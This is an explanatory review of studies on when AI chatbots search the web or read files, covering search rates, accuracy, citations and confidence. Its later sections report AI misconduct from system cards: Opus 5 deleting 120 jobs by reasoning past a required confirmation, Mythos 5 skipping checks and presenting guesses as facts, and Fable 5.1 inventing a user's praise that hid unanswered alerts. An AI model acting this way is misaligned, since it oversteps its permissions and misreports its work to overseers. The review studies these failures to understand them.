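Claude searched on almost six times as many prompts as GPT-5.3-chat, although it had searched least in the donated conversations. The donated Claude conversations included older models, and Claude's users may have asked for more help with code. The test also used the companies' APIs, where the models' instructions can differ from those in the apps. A model's search rate in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another. ChatGPT had previously searched on 500 of these prompts, but GPT-5.3-chat did not search on at least 360 of them.

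Search raised the accuracy grades of three models by 0.5 to 0.7 points but lowered Claude's by 0.12. Completeness grades rose for all four models, by 0.96 points for GPT-5.3-chat but only 0.17 for Claude. Relevance improved clearly for GPT-5.3-chat and DeepSeek, hardly changed for Grok and fell slightly for Claude.

Searching more often was not associated with better answers overall. Grok searched more than five times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, but their average accuracy grades across all 1,000 prompts were about 3.95 and 3.90, respectively.

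These grades are rough. Three of the researchers graded 30 replies, and the automated accuracy grade was within one point of their median for only 67% of them. The researchers' own accuracy grades were usually within a point of each other, but by a stricter measure they agreed barely more than they would by chance. The large gains from search are probably real, since the same grader marked both versions of each answer. The small drop for Claude is less certain. In a separate analysis, the team gave a search tool to the model that checked individual claims, but they mention none for this grader. Without one, the grader could have marked down correct news that it had never seen.

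### The effect of the instructions

To separate the effect of the model from the effect of its instructions, Amani and colleagues exchanged the search instructions of three OpenAI models and sent the 1,000 prompts again. The table shows how many prompts each model searched for:

| Model | GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
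| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

The choice of model affected how often the assistant searched much more than the instructions did. Under the same instructions, o4-mini searched 3.4 to 4.4 times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. Even when told to err on the side of searching, GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 17% of the prompts. The instructions had a smaller effect: o4-mini searched on about a quarter fewer prompts with GPT-5.3-chat's instructions than with its own.

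The team added these instructions as a developer message, and OpenAI may send other instructions that outsiders can't remove, so the exchange may understate how much a full system prompt matters. It still suggests that a developer building on one of these models can't rely on a paragraph of instructions to fix when it searches.

A user's results can also depend on which model answers. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would switch paying users to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the two models differ in how readily they search, the assistant could search to answer a question before the user reaches the limit, then answer the same question from memory afterward.

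### Were the unsearched questions just easier?

All four models got their best grades on the prompts they didn't search for. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are "quite good at judging" when they can answer from memory, but the grades support a weaker conclusion.

With search turned off, GPT-5.3-chat scored 2.81 on the prompts it had chosen to search for when search was available, and 3.97 on the rest. The other models also scored lower on the prompts they had chosen to search for, by 0.95 to 1.35 points. The models therefore showed a real ability to direct their searches toward prompts they answered less well from memory.

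But a high average on the unsearched prompts doesn't mean that searching would have been pointless. Some of those prompts were probably easy for any model. The grader's instructions are to judge creative writing by its internal consistency, so a poem could get full marks for accuracy without stating any facts. Other unsearched prompts may have had wrong answers that a search would have corrected, and the poems' high scores would offset those errors in the average.

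Forcing the models to search on the prompts they answered without searching would show whether their grades rise. The paper reports no such test. It compares search on and off only for prompts where the model had chosen to search. If a forced search raised GPT-5.3-chat's grade on its 860 unsearched prompts from 3.97 to, say, 4.4, the model's decisions would look much worse, but every number in the paper would be the same.

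Search must have helped Grok on many prompts that GPT-5.3-chat answered from memory. It raised Grok's accuracy by an average of 0.51 points on 766 prompts, or about 390 points in total. If the whole gain had come from the 140 prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat also searched, Grok's accuracy on them would have had to rise by an average of about 2.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. GPT-5.3-chat itself gained only 0.69 points on those prompts. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives a similar result.

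That doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-chat should have searched for them, because it may remember things that Grok and DeepSeek don't. Claude's results are also evidence against more searching, since its hundreds of extra searches didn't improve its accuracy grade. Still, the Grok and DeepSeek results make it doubtful that GPT-5.3-chat was right not to search on 86% of the prompts.

The paper's counts of search results imply that all four models searched for about 129 of the same prompts, nearly all the prompts GPT-5.3-chat searched for. So the models seem to agree on a core of obvious cases and differ in how many other prompts they search for.

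This fits Wu and colleagues' finding, based on their probes, that it is easier to predict whether a model needs help than whether a tool will provide it. Searching where memory is weak requires predicting only whether the model needs help.

### From one search to several

An assistant that decides to search must also decide how many queries to run. In the donated conversations, Amani and colleagues counted an average of 1.8 queries per searched prompt for Claude, 2.6 for DeepSeek, 3.1 for ChatGPT and 4.6 for Grok. Some prompts led to more than ten queries.

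Claude sent its queries one at a time, while the others often sent several at once. Sending them together is faster, but an assistant that reads each result before sending the next query can stop early, as in Wald's sequential testing. It can also write better queries. On all the services, later queries tended to be more specific about dates, places or names.

The services also search different parts of the web. Reddit and YouTube were among the sites that appeared most often in the results for ChatGPT and Grok, but neither appeared at all in Claude's. How useful a search is therefore depends partly on which search engine the model uses. Reddit might help more with a question about how long a vacuum cleaner lasts than with one about a drug.

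Even after searching, an assistant doesn't base every sentence of its reply on what it found. The team split replies into separate claims and checked each one against the pages the assistant had retrieved. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support there and presumably came from the model's memory. Another 14% to 53%, depending on the service and setting, had support only in pages that ChatGPT, Claude or Grok had retrieved but not cited, so the user can't easily check them.

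The ungrounded claims were also less accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, ChatGPT's ungrounded claims averaged 2.84 for accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting link beside them. For Grok, the figures were 3.40 and 4.40. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek, and the sample for Claude was too small to be sure there was a gap.

Part of the gap may come from how the team measured accuracy. GPT-4o-mini with web search graded the individual claims, and a claim that no retrieved page supports may also be hard for it to confirm. Even so, a reply with links can mix checked facts with remembered ones in the same paragraph, and the unchecked ones deserve more suspicion than the nearby links suggest.

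### Questions on both sides of the cutoff

Real prompts are rarely labelled with whether the model should search. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) therefore wrote 400 multiple-choice questions for which the right decision should be clear. Half ask for well-known facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half come from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models they tested were trained. One asks which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question also offers the option "Not enough information to answer".

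A model with a search tool should use it for the news questions and answer the others from memory. Each model received two scores, both between −1 and 1.

The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions. A model gains a point when it searches and answers correctly. It loses a point when it doesn't search and either answers wrongly or chooses "Not enough information". It also loses a point if it answers correctly without searching but gives a reason that an automated judge rejects, since this suggests a lucky guess. Every other outcome scores zero, including a wrong answer after a search. The score is the total divided by the number of questions.

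The Knowledge Integrity Score covers the well-known facts. A model gains a point for answering correctly from memory with an acceptable reason, and loses one for searching or responding that it lacks information.

| Model | Searched, news questions | Searched, well-known facts | Net Awareness | Knowledge Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
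| Mistral Small | 20% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast distinguished well-known facts from news questions very well. Each searched for only 2 of the 200 well-known facts. With search available, both answered 83% of the news questions correctly. Without it, GPT-5 mini answered 37% correctly and Grok 4 Fast 24%.

Mistral Small had the highest Knowledge Integrity Score of the three, which shows why one score isn't enough. A model that never searches can't lose points for needless searches. Its results on the 191 news questions that ran properly were:

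- It searched for 39 and got 38 right.
- It answered 62 from memory and got 42 right.
- It chose "Not enough information" for the other 90, without searching.

In those 90 cases, Mistral Small didn't use a tool that could probably have found the answer. It chose "Not enough information" for 47% of the news questions when it could search and 43% when it couldn't, so having the tool hardly changed its behaviour.

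Pathirage and Srijomkwan suggest that the model may detect the gap without acting on it, though it could also just have a general tendency to pick "Not enough information." The second explanation is less likely, because without a search tool, no model picked that option for more than 0.5% of the well-known facts. However, the multiple-choice format may have encouraged the habit by making the option look like a legitimate final answer, while a person who asks an assistant about gold prices would expect it to look them up.

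The questions cover only two extremes, well-known facts and recent news. Every model got at least 98.5% of the well-known facts right from memory. None of the questions tests whether a model would search for an old but obscure fact, such as who played the harmonica on a 1970s theme tune. Deciding to search may well be harder in that case, since nothing in the question suggests that the model's knowledge is out of date.

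### The effect of words such as "recent"

The wording of the news questions may also have made the decision easier. About 58% of them contained an obvious hint about time, such as "recent", "latest" or the year 2025, while only one of the 200 questions about well-known facts did. A model could do well just by searching whenever a question contained such a hint.

To test this, Pathirage and Srijomkwan looked separately at the news questions without such hints:

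| Model | Searched, with a time hint | Searched, without one | Net Awareness, with a time hint | Net Awareness, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | −0.28 | −0.81 |

The two better models still searched for most of the questions without hints, so they were responding to more than the words on this list. But they did not search for about a fifth of those questions. People often ask about news without saying that it is new, as when Wired asked the chatbots why the United States had captured Maduro.

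The two groups of questions may differ in other ways, though. Questions without a time hint may be easier to answer from general knowledge, so skipping the search may sometimes have been reasonable. A cleaner experiment would ask each question with and without the word "latest", and would add time words to questions about well-known facts. The test included only one question of that last kind, so the 1% search rate doesn't show whether a model would skip the search if someone asked for "the current capital of France".

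A user who wants an up-to-date answer can include a date or ask the assistant to search. The leaked instructions for GPT-5.3-chat require it to obey an explicit request to look something up.

### Faults in the experiment

Pathirage and Srijomkwan checked their own code and found several faults, some of which affect the comparison between models. They had meant to tell every model to search only for current information or for obscure facts it did not know, but GPT-5 mini never received that instruction. Grok 4 Fast received it, along with a stray line about extracting data from invoices, and still searched almost as often as GPT-5 mini. The instruction by itself therefore doesn't stop a model from searching, though it could have had more effect on Mistral Small, which also received it.

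The study also tested two other models, but its code couldn't reliably detect when they had searched. The code recorded a search whenever Gemini 2.5 Flash replied, so it counted 400 searches for 400 questions. Gemini's Knowledge Integrity Score of −1, the worst possible, is therefore meaningless. From reading the code, the researchers considered the search indicators for GPT-5 mini, Grok and Mistral plausible, but they hadn't kept the raw replies that would confirm this.

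Some of the questions were also faulty. A few refer to "the article" without naming it, so no search could answer them. One answer key depends on a television premiere on "Sunday, November 18, 2025", which was a Tuesday. Others are easy to guess, and models that answered news questions without search were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Language models wrote and checked all the questions, no person reviewed the full set, and each model answered each question only once. Small differences between the scores therefore mean little, but faults of this size are unlikely to explain the gap between search rates of 90% and 20% on the news questions.

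The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, are harder to interpret. The code recorded a search for 124 of the news questions (64%), but 79 of those apparent searches were followed by the final answer "Not enough information". In 31 of the 79 cases, the stated reason was that the date in the question was "future" or "fictional". The experiment cut Haiku's replies off at 100 tokens, then used a second call to turn the text into a final choice. The search results may never have reached that second call. If so, Haiku was right to search, but its final answers were produced without the results.

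## Does searching make the answer correct?

Searching helps most when the model lacks a fact that the web contains. It helps less when the model could have answered from memory, and it can do harm if the question has no answer or the model relies on the wrong page.

### Questions about the day's news

The strongest recent evidence for searching comes from questions about news that broke after the models' training ended. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026. A language model wrote each question, with five answer choices, from a BBC News article published that day. With search on, Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% correctly. GPT-5 got 85.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini got 69.0%.

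On the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, the team also tested the chatbots with search turned off. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's errors rose from about one a day to about 12, out of 25 questions. Random guessing would get 20% right, so the chatbots probably knew even fewer answers than they got right without search. Under the lookup rule, a gain of 31 to 46 percentage points would justify almost any ordinary search.

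The multiple-choice format raised the chatbots' scores, though. On one day in April, the team asked the same questions with and without the list of possible answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with the list and about 71% without it. The questions also suit search unusually well, because a reporter had just published the answer to each one.

### Questions with no answer

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer. They matched the two halves for length and subject so that a model couldn't spot the unanswerable ones by their style. Nine models took the test from memory and then with a tool that could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. For an unanswerable question, the correct response was to abstain, for example by admitting doubt or asking for clarification.

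| Why there is no answer | Example | Answerable questions right, without → with search | Correct abstentions, without → with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
| Missing detail | What is the capital of Georgia? | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |
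| Overall | | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |

The paper's summary gives a relative gain of 24.0% in answer accuracy and a relative loss of 12.8% in abstention. In percentage points, the gain is 13.3 and the loss is 7.0. Among answerable questions, search helped most on those whose answers the models recalled least well, and least on those they could mostly answer without searching.

Most of the drop in correct abstentions comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained correctly 60.8% of the time without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models fell by an average of only 2.5 points, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by 12.6. Even on the paper's averages, which include Hermes3-3B, search would increase the total number of right responses unless about two thirds of the questions had no answer, which is surely rare in ordinary use.

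The Georgia question is a different problem because it could refer to the country or the US state. Even without search, the models usually answered such questions instead of pointing out the ambiguity. A search can find both capitals, but it can't show which place the user meant.

### What extra searches buy

To compare costs, Xie and colleagues count the tokens that a model writes and reads, and add a charge for each search:

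cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

Token use per right response is the weighted total for all the questions divided by the number of right responses, including correct abstentions. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, reads 4,000 and searches twice to answer a question. The tokens it reads count as 1,000 and the two searches together count as another 1,000, so the weighted total is 2,200 tokens. If the model does the same on ten questions and gets five right, it uses 4,400 weighted tokens per right response.

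Search doubled the average number of tokens used per correct answer, from 382 to 765. This average understates the number of tokens needed for each additional correct answer. GPT-4o-mini used about five times as many tokens per question with search, but its share of correct answers rose only from about 55.5% to 59.7%, so each additional correct answer took roughly 10,000 tokens.

In one experiment, researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini make anywhere from 0 to 19 searches per question. The first search improved accuracy sharply, and the gains levelled off at about seven searches. Beyond that, the cost kept rising and the model kept getting worse at declining questions it should not have answered. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct answer, while overall accuracy fell slightly, from 60.4% to 60.0%.

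Replacing Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages as the search source raised the models' cost per correct response 3.6-fold but lowered answer accuracy by only 1.3 points. Live web search gave the best answers of the four sources tested, but models using it correctly declined to answer least often.

One reason may be that people write pages about what is known. For example, few pages about tiger cubs say that tigers don't lay eggs. Only 13% to 22% of the pages that models retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that there was no answer. The models correctly abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant pages seemed to offer an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated there was no answer.

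That contrast probably exaggerates the effect of the pages, because a famous unsolved problem attracts pages that call it unsolved and is also easy for a model to recognize. For each question, the team added ten artificial pages that said there was no answer. Correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points, though the search tool may have ranked many of those pages too low for the models to see them.

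### Poor queries and needless ones

To find out why chatbots with search still make mistakes, Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found nothing adequate. In 32.7%, it had found a page on the right subject that gave different details. It had found the right page and misread it in only 3.3%. These shares are rough, because all three models agreed on just over half of the errors. Still, finding the right page is clearly harder for chatbots than reading it.

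A badly worded query or a gap in the search engine's index can cause such failures. The team's categories don't separate the two.

A query can also repeat a user's mistake. In another test, the team changed one detail in each question. One question asked what percentage of Project 2025's policies the White House had already started or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation. The BBC article gave a figure of 53%, but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that searches for the Heritage Foundation's estimate may find the 53% figure and wrongly confirm that it came from the foundation.

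The four chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70%, while GPT-5 scored 19%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing among six options. Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed 78% of the false details but gave the right answer only 46% of the time. The team designed these questions to mislead, so ordinary slips of memory may do less damage. The chatbots might have done just as badly without searching, so the scores don't show that searching made them more likely to accept false details.

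When a model can't solve a mathematics problem, it often lacks a line of reasoning, which a search is unlikely to supply. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, access to a library of mathematical texts and solved problems. In one version, the software used the whole problem as the query and showed the model the results before it started. With this crude query, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 75.8% on school-level problems and from 44.2% to 42.4% on 500 harder ones.

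In another version, the model chose when to search and wrote its own queries, and its accuracy on the harder problems rose to 50.6%. The search results can't explain this gain. On the problems where the model searched, the change fixed 25 answers and spoiled 25, so the net gain of 32 problems must have come from the ones where it didn't search. The team credits the model's ability to recognize when it needs help. A simpler possibility is that the new instructions made it reason better, since the two versions used different prompts.

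Searching sometimes supplied the missing fact. One problem required the model to factor x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 completely. From memory, the model treated x⁴ + 4 as if it could not be factored further. With the search tool, it looked up an identity named after the mathematician Sophie Germain, which splits that expression into two factors, and got the right answer. Its query already contained her name, so the model had picked out the identity before it searched.

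### Weak, planted and missing sources

A search can also find a page that is false, as when Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog contest turned up in ChatGPT's answers. Two tests from August 2026 looked at false claims that were already circulating, and their results conflict.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false stories. Several models repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity published its corrections. A correction on the web therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the chatbot still has to search for the correction, find it and base its answer on it.

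The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, got better results with foreign propaganda. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that they put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled it, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A model can therefore give a better answer than the pages a search returns if it judges them critically. State propaganda may be an easier case than a new fake image, because journalists have often debunked it already.

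A reliable source can also mislead if it addresses a slightly different question. A BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. English-language sources give 10–12%, and Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots relied on those sources instead. All six chatbots scored lowest in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. The team sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages rank higher in the search results.

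An empty search result is evidence against a claim only to the extent that the search would have found support for the claim if it were true. Suppose a model gives a reported event a 50% chance of being real. If a search would turn up a real event 90% of the time, and never a false one, an empty result should lower that chance to about 9%. If the search would find a real event only 30% of the time, the chance should still be about 41%.

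An empty search result would be strong evidence that a president had not been captured the day before, but very weak evidence that an accident had not happened in an Indian village. The failed searches in Suzgun and colleagues' test were concentrated on local details of the second kind. The team counted empty results together with inadequate ones, so its figures don't show how often a chatbot took an empty result as proof that something hadn't happened.

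### When memory and the web disagree

Searching can lead a model to give a wrong answer when it remembers the right one. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B tools for searching the web, running code and reading files. Its score rose from 4.8% to 15.2% on GAIA, a set of tasks designed around tools, but fell from 44.9% to 39.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The team attributes the drop to "indiscriminate retrieval" overriding correct memories.

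The GPQA score also fell when the model reasoned before answering. It fell with a model four times as large too, but by only one point when that model reasoned first. The scores don't prove the team's explanation, because long search results could also distract a model without contradicting anything it remembers. The loss is avoidable, though. Qwen3-8B scored 58.6% on GPQA when it reasoned about what it needed and left the tool calls to separate helper models, compared with 50.0% when it reasoned without tools.

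Models also make the opposite mistake of finding evidence but relying on their own reasoning or prior beliefs instead. This accounted for 8.2% of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified. The share was 21.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, although it was one of the most accurate chatbots in the test.

Some of these errors are debatable. One BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles. The usual figure is 4,096 km, or about 2,545 miles, which matched a different answer option, so a chatbot that chose the more precise figure was marked wrong. A model that always trusted the page would have scored better on this question, but it would also have accepted the false hot-dog ranking that put Germain first. As with the drug dose, the model does better if it treats its memory and the page as two pieces of evidence.

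### Links that don't support the answer

A link shows that a chatbot found a page, but the page may not support the claim beside the link. In Anthropic's example of a web search, the quotation cited for Claude Shannon's birthplace ended before it mentioned a town.

For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), one of the largest international audits of chatbots' news answers, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. The assistants had improved in the BBC's own tests, where the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%.

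The 45% doesn't necessarily conflict with chatbots getting over 90% of news questions right, because the two studies measured different things. The journalists judged whole answers and counted bad sourcing as a fault. Suzgun and colleagues checked whether a chatbot picked the correct fact from a list.

In the February test, how often a model gave links was a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Publishers' restrictions may affect which pages a chatbot can cite. Every question came from the BBC, which restricts AI companies' access to its site. Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did, but they usually found the answer elsewhere.

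*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) grades an answer's sources separately from its facts, using standards set by journalists and other experts. In its tests, four leading models failed in different ways on sourcing, factual accuracy and neutrality. An answer with no sources gets no source score, so a model that cites only when it has a good source could look better than one that always cites something.

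### Civic facts and voting rules

People can lose a vote or a benefit because of a mistake about official rules, and the correct answer is usually on a government website. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and doubt, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

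Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the most sensitive questions. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Searching can easily cause that last mistake, because an accurate page about England may be wrong for a reader in Scotland. Repeating the questions daily also revealed inconsistencies that a single round would have missed.

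In a more recent audit covering the US midterm elections, researchers put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search services. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes NPR's report on the audit. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

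The differences between chatbots were larger than those between questions, which suggests that many of the right answers were available and that some chatbots were much better than others at finding or using them.

### Does searching make a model overconfident?

If a search fails, a model should become less sure of its answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model. They gave it factual questions with and without search, and mathematical problems with and without a tool for running code. They then compared its stated confidence across set-ups on the questions it got wrong in all of them.

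| Test | Tool | Confidence when wrong, no tool | With the tool | With the tool, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. The researchers attribute the increase to noisy, ambiguous search results. Code gives clearer feedback because a faulty program may crash or print an impossible result.

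The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the tools from those of the subjects, since the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. A fairer comparison would give the model both tools for the same questions. It is also uncertain whether much larger models behave the same way.

A model can become more confident in its wrong answers and still be less overconfident overall. On Natural Questions, the trained model with search was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% from memory. Its confidence in its wrong answers rose by only 7 points, so the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy probably shrank. But its remaining errors became harder to spot, because it stated them with about 95% confidence after apparently looking them up.

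## When should a model read the files and documents it has?

A model should be much more willing to read relevant files than to search the web. A web search can fail because nobody has published the fact, but the answer to a question about an uploaded contract or a program on the user's computer is usually in a file that the model can open in a second.

The case for reading is strong under the lookup rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and reading the file subtracts 0.005 points but makes the model right 98% of the time. Reading is then worthwhile unless the model could answer correctly at least 97.75% of the time without it. A model will rarely come close to that accuracy on a private file it hasn't read.

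Most contracts, invoices and programs resemble others of their kind, so much of what a model writes about a file it hasn't opened will be right. The wrong parts will sound just as plausible, so guessing can easily seem almost as good as reading the file.

A file is also a more reliable source about its own contents than a web page is about the world. A web page can give the wrong dose for a drug, but a function's code determines what the function does. The comments above the function and the project's manual can still be wrong, because somebody may have forgotten to update them.

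### A function that does more than its name suggests

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding assistant whether it is safe to run `validate_order` a second time when a customer reloads the page. Without opening the file, the assistant answers that the function checks whether the order is complete and returns true or false, so running it twice does no harm. That would be true of most functions with this name. Then the assistant opens the file:

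```python
def validate_order(order):
    if not order.items:
        return False
    for item in order.items:
        stock[item.sku] -= item.quantity
    return True
```

The assistant's first answer was wrong about what the programmer needed to know. The function accepts any order with at least one item, then subtracts the items from the shop's stock. If the shop has 10 kettles and a customer orders 3, the first run leaves 7 in the records and the reload leaves 4.

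Reading six lines exposed the error, but the assistant still has to find where the program creates `stock`. It might be the live inventory, or it might be a temporary copy that the program makes each time the page loads, in which case the second run would be harmless. The assistant can skip the code that sends the receipt, because nothing there is likely to change the answer.

The assistant might not have doubted itself enough to look, because `validate_order` is such a familiar function name. A fixed habit of opening any file the question is about avoids this problem, as topic rules do for web search.

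### Tests of careless investigation

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes two tests of whether the model looks carefully at material it already has. In "Lazy investigation", Claude has to find out why a job on a simulated computer cluster is failing. It can delete jobs or cordon a machine, which means stopping the cluster from sending it new work. The evidence is confusing, and a model that stops reading too soon may cordon a machine that can be shown to be healthy. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to reach the right conclusion on every problem, though recent ones had come close.

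The right decision in every problem was to take no action, so a model that never acted would also get full marks. Anthropic acknowledges this, and explains that Opus 4.7 scored higher than the newer Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant, not more thorough. Including some faulty machines would distinguish thoroughness from hesitancy. Even a perfect score on 50 problems would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%.

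Opus 5 can also be too bold. In another of Anthropic's simulations, it received a reminder that any deletion needed the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. The model quoted the reminder in its private reasoning, decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was confirmation enough, and deleted 120 jobs. More reading would not have prevented this failure, because the model had already read the relevant text and found a way to justify the deletion anyway.

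In the other test, "Uncritically reporting flawed results", Claude has to analyse some data using a small set of programs it is given. Either the data has a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the existing code handles the data badly. For example, if a thermometer reads 20, 21 and 22 degrees and then breaks, the code might record the broken measurement as 0, which would make the average 15.75 instead of 21. The program would run without any error message, so Claude has to notice the problem by looking at the code and the data. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 all identified the problem in every case.

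Anthropic calls these errors obvious, and a test that three models have mastered can no longer show which is most careful. The progress is recent, though. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it reported that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported.

Mythos 5 did less well in everyday work than on the flawed-data test. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on that model's system card, describes cases Anthropic found in 886 sessions of internal use where the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Anthropic's examples of where that model falls short of a human researcher also include skipped checks and fabrication. Anthropic was looking for failures in both cases, so the examples don't show how common failures are, only that a model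 can catch every planted error in a short test and still neglect easy checks in longer work.

The honesty evaluations in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, include neither test. Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced broader testing that covers longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. As with Opus 4.7, this improvement could come from more caution rather than more reading.

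### Describing a file that isn't there

If a user writes "Summarize the attached contract" and the upload has failed, the model should reply that it has received no contract. Sometimes it invents a summary instead, because the request makes a summary the most likely next text and the model was trained on enough contracts to write a convincing one.

OpenAI measured a similar failure when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It removed the images from a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The size of the drop suggests that training can fix most of this problem. Software can also help by giving the model a count of the attachments.

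Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" for when a model invents or seriously misrepresents files, tool results or earlier messages. The company looks for this in thousands of simulated sessions with each model. It found slightly more input hallucination in Opus 5 than in earlier models, though the difference was within the expected noise. It found less in Mythos 5.1 than in previous models.

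The failure still occurs in real use. Somebody at Anthropic asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model reset the counter after reporting that a user had told it "well done Claude!" It had made up both the message and the user's name. Anthropic saw erratic behaviour of this general kind in fewer than 0.001% of the model's replies. But the count was meant to show whether people were responding, and the invented message hid that they weren't.

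### Following memory instead of the document

A model can also open a document and then answer from memory. Suppose an employee uploads a stock-option agreement that gives them 30 days after leaving to buy their shares, and the model answers 90 days, the usual period. The employee has good reason to trust that answer, because the model had the agreement.

Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on the document test in Google's FACTS benchmark. Graders first check that an answer deals with the request, then whether the document supports all of its claims. A single unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so the share of claims that are unsupported can be much lower than the 38% of answers that failed. For example, if every answer made 20 independent claims and the document supported each with a probability of 97.6%, about 62% of the answers would pass.

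However, an answer fails the test whether the model adds a true fact from memory or an invented one, so the test doesn't single out conflicts between the document and the model's memory. A more direct test would be to change a detail in the document, such as the 90 days in an ordinary agreement, and check which version the model gives.

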